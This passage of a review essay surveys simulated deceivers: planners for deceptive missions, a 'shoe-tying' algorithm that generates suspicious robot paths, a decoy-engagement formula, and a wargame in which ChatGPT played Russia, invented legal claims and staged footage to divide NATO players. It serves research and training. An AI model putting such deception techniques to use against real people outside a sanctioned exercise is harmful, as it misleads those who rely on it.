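| 5 | 108 | 201 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 78 | 179 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 33 | 97 | 9.9 | 4.6 |

The full version produced much more varied plans when it succeeded, but it solved fewer than 6% of the problems when asked for ten plans. It took about 8 minutes per problem, while the simple version took less than half a minute. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not compare their planner with the 2023 method. They say that no existing diverse planner supports simulators, although they describe the 2023 method as one that does.

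Neither team has tested its planner on deception. Benke and colleagues mention deceptive mission planning as a motive, but their method assumes a single agent whose actions have predictable results. It may still be able to find permissive behaviours, because the opponent cooperates in the relaxed problem, so one planner can choose both sides' moves as if they were a single agent. The features of Abdelwahed and colleagues could then remove repetition. For the Greeks outside Troy, an analyst could count two plans as different only if they need the Trojans to do different things. Getting the Trojans to open a gate would be a different behaviour from getting them to surrender, but it wouldn't matter which gate they opened. Neither planner can find the belief that would make the Trojans do either.

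### Suspicious behaviour for training recognizers

Simulated deceivers can also provide examples for people and programs that have to spot real ones. Recordings of suspicious behaviour are scarce, especially from before a crime is committed. *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating examples with a planner. The paper marks some of the agent's possible goals as risky and defines three kinds of behaviour around them. In obfuscation, the agent keeps a risky goal looking about as probable as another one. In loitering, it moves aimlessly near a risky goal. In deception, it makes some other goal look at least as probable as its real one.

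The deceptive agent uses a new method called the shoe-tying algorithm, named after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while following a suspect. The agent plans the best path to its real goal, follows half of it, walks to a random place, and repeats this until it is within the radius of maximum probability, where an observer would identify the goal anyway.

The right-angled triangle example, where the radius is 4, shows a flaw in the algorithm. If a random detour leaves the agent 6 units from its real goal, following half of the next path brings it to 3 units away, so it reveals its goal before the next detour begins. The program also checks the distance only after each detour, so it stops only when a random detour happens to end within the radius. The agent could wander for a very long time on a large map.

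Masters and colleagues showed 30 people video clips and gave them buttons marked "Suspicious", "Stop" and "Safe" to press. The clips showed robots moving boxes in a warehouse, robots in a hospital with MRI machines they must not touch, and deliveries of chemicals that could make a bomb if combined. Two kinds of clip showed an agent taking the best route to a safe or dangerous goal.

| Behaviour | Viewers who pressed "Suspicious" | Steps before they did | Distance from a risky goal at that point | Actions from "Suspicious" to "Stop" |
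|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Best route to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 84.7% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87.4% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Deception | 88.4% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |

This study tested deception on people. Deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to a risky goal before viewers became suspicious, a statistically significant difference. Loitering kept viewers suspicious the longest. Masters and colleagues suggest a strategic use for it, in which a loitering decoy could hold an observer's attention while a second agent goes to the real goal.

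They also claim that the generated plans were more suspicious than both best-route plans, but this is true only of the route to a safe goal. Viewers flagged the direct route to a dangerous goal most often. The study's design probably also contributed to the high percentages, because viewers knew that someone might have tampered with the robots, and four of the five kinds of clip showed an agent heading for a dangerous goal. A guard who sees one intruder in a thousand visitors would have less reason to press the button. The study also didn't test the main purpose, since nobody used the clips to train a recognizer or a member of staff.

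### Simulated targets

A deceiver in a simulation also needs someone to deceive. Turner and colleagues offer a formula for whether a computer attacker engages with a machine in the first place:

score = (B − S) − R × (E − D).

B is the attacker's belief that the machine is worth attacking, and S is the attacker's scepticism that the machine is what it seems. E is the attacker's experience with deception, D is how convincing the deception is, and R is how closely the attacker has examined the machine. The attacker engages if the score is positive. With B = 0.85, S = 0.15, E = 0.9, D = 0.8 and R = 1.5, the score is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55.

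Turner and colleagues chose these values for people in the Tularosa experiment who didn't know that the network contained decoys. When they varied the values at random, 99.99% of the simulated attackers engaged with the decoys. For people warned about decoys, the score was 0.25 and 97% of the simulated attackers engaged. Turner and colleagues conclude that the formula agrees with the experiment, in which warned people still often engaged with decoys.

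The agreement is weak evidence because Turner and colleagues chose the values after looking at the same experiments they later compared their results with. The paper also gives a second set of values for the same two groups, which would produce scores of 0.19 and 0. A score of 0 would mean that only about half of the people with a warning engaged. The paper also defines R as a number between 0 and 1 but uses values from 1.1 to 1.7.

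The formula also handles genuine machines poorly. Turner and colleagues set D to 0 for a group that met no deception, which gave a score of −1.07, and no simulated attacker engaged. They count this as a success because the group had no decoys to engage with. But taken literally, the formula predicts that experienced attackers would leave a genuine machine alone. If D measured how real a machine looks, a genuine machine would have a D of 1 and a score of 0.23, and attackers would engage. Turner and colleagues plan to test the model in hacking competitions and to measure signs of stress there, such as heart rate.

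Deception can also target a whole population. Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018) modelled cooperation and the spread of deception among agents exposed to "fake news". Monash University's *Information theoretic modelling of deception* describes the wider project, which builds on the same theory as Kopp's four ways of attacking an opponent's information. The outcome of interest in a population is how many agents cooperate, which a deceiver may be able to change without misleading any agent about a particular partner.

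Suppose each agent gains 3 by cooperating with an honest partner and loses 5 by cooperating with a cheat. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as the agent thinks that fewer than 3/8 of the others are cheats. If 10% are cheats but false reports persuade everyone that 40% are, cooperation stops. This deception depends on agents' false beliefs about the population as a whole and doesn't require deceiving a general.

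### Language models as wargame adversaries

Language models can play an opponent without anyone writing rules for each situation. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these models reason about wargames, using 1,208 questions from a Chinese platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. The questions cover the battlefield situation, the opponent's attitude to risk and reward, and the choice of strategy.

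On the opponent questions, people without special training scored 77.9, while the best model, DeepSeek R1, scored 49.1. On strategy, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0, which was better than average participants (45.0) but well below elite players (92.3). These models are from early 2025, and companies have since released far more capable ones.

Yin and colleagues include "deceptive tactical decision-making" among their types of strategy question but report no separate score for it. They also built an agent based on the OODA loop. Its design passes an assessment of the situation and the opponent to a module that chooses a strategy. In the version they tested, these parts were not yet connected, so the language model chose a strategy directly from its observations, and hand-written rules worked out the details.

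Yin and colleagues judged this agent only by its win rate, which can't show whether it deceived anybody. Across 16 scenarios, it won about 41% of its games against two demonstration programs. It won 19% against the program playing red and 63% against the one playing blue. In four scenarios it never beat red but won at least 70% of its games against blue. The difference probably comes from scenarios that favour one side, or from one program being better than the other, at least as much as from the agent's reasoning.

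*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard with a naval escort. The model's instructions assigned weights to Russian priorities and institutions, and penalized moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home.

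The model practiced deception without a separate planner for it. It invented a legal basis for the Russian presence, staged video footage that made a Norwegian inspection look like aggression, and described undersea operations as untraceable. The footage and a protest to the United Nations divided the NATO players between those who wanted to remain assertive and those who urged restraint.

The organizers didn't measure whether any player formed a false belief, but at least one player spotted a false claim. When the model cited a 1974 maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone", the Latvian representative pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. Wolfe credits the model with inventing a legal framework that put pressure on NATO, but lists this citation among its factual errors. The outputs don't show whether the model was bluffing or mistaken. It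 had to give a short rationale but didn't have to list the alternatives it had rejected, which Wolfe recommends requiring in future games. Even a fuller explanation would need checking, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a move it chose in some other way.

### What would make a simulated deceiver realistic?

The NATO representatives and four outside experts on Russia judged whether the model's behaviour was plausible. They recognized its preference for ambiguous and deniable moves, but several found it too measured. It never made a nuclear threat and escalated step by step. The experts described Russian leaders as more willing to take sudden, disproportionate risks. Wolfe suggests that the penalty for escalation and the lack of a profile of the country's leader may both have contributed to this restraint.

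Expert judgement can expose such faults, but these experts knew that an AI was playing and had only one game to judge. A better test would give them records of several games, some with a human team playing Russia, without telling them which were which. If they identified the AI only about half the time, its play would look human to them. Its play could still misrepresent Russia, because experts may share a mistaken picture of an adversary they rarely see making decisions.

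A more direct test would compare the agent with people who have the same goal, information and equipment. Researchers could record when people choose to deceive, what they hide or show, and what they do when the target fails to respond. They would use some of the games to set the agent's parameters and the rest to test whether it predicted what people did. Turner and colleagues' comparison did not separate these two steps.

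An agent that matches people's average behavior may still make decisions differently. Suppose human raiders use the decoy in 60% of raids but leave it behind whenever the defender ignored the last one. An agent that used the decoy at random in 60% of raids would match their overall rate but not their response to a failed decoy. Another difference would appear if both the people and the agent were told that the defender was already going north, and only the people then saved the decoy.

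How closely a simulated agent must resemble a real adversary depends on the purpose. For analysts who want new tactics, one that no human would think of is a good result if it also works in a more detailed simulator and against other opponents. An opponent used for training must also make the mistakes a real adversary would make.

Winning in the simulator is poor evidence of realism. In the original corridor example, a raid succeeds 76% of the time with the decoy and 55% of the time without it. Raiders who used the decoy in 60% of raids would succeed about 68% of the time. An agent that always used the decoy would win more often than these raiders but behave less like them. It might also be winning because of a gap in the target's program. A simulated guard programmed to walk towards lights will still do so after fifty lanterns, and a deceiver that relies on this has learned to exploit a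 flaw in the guard's programming.
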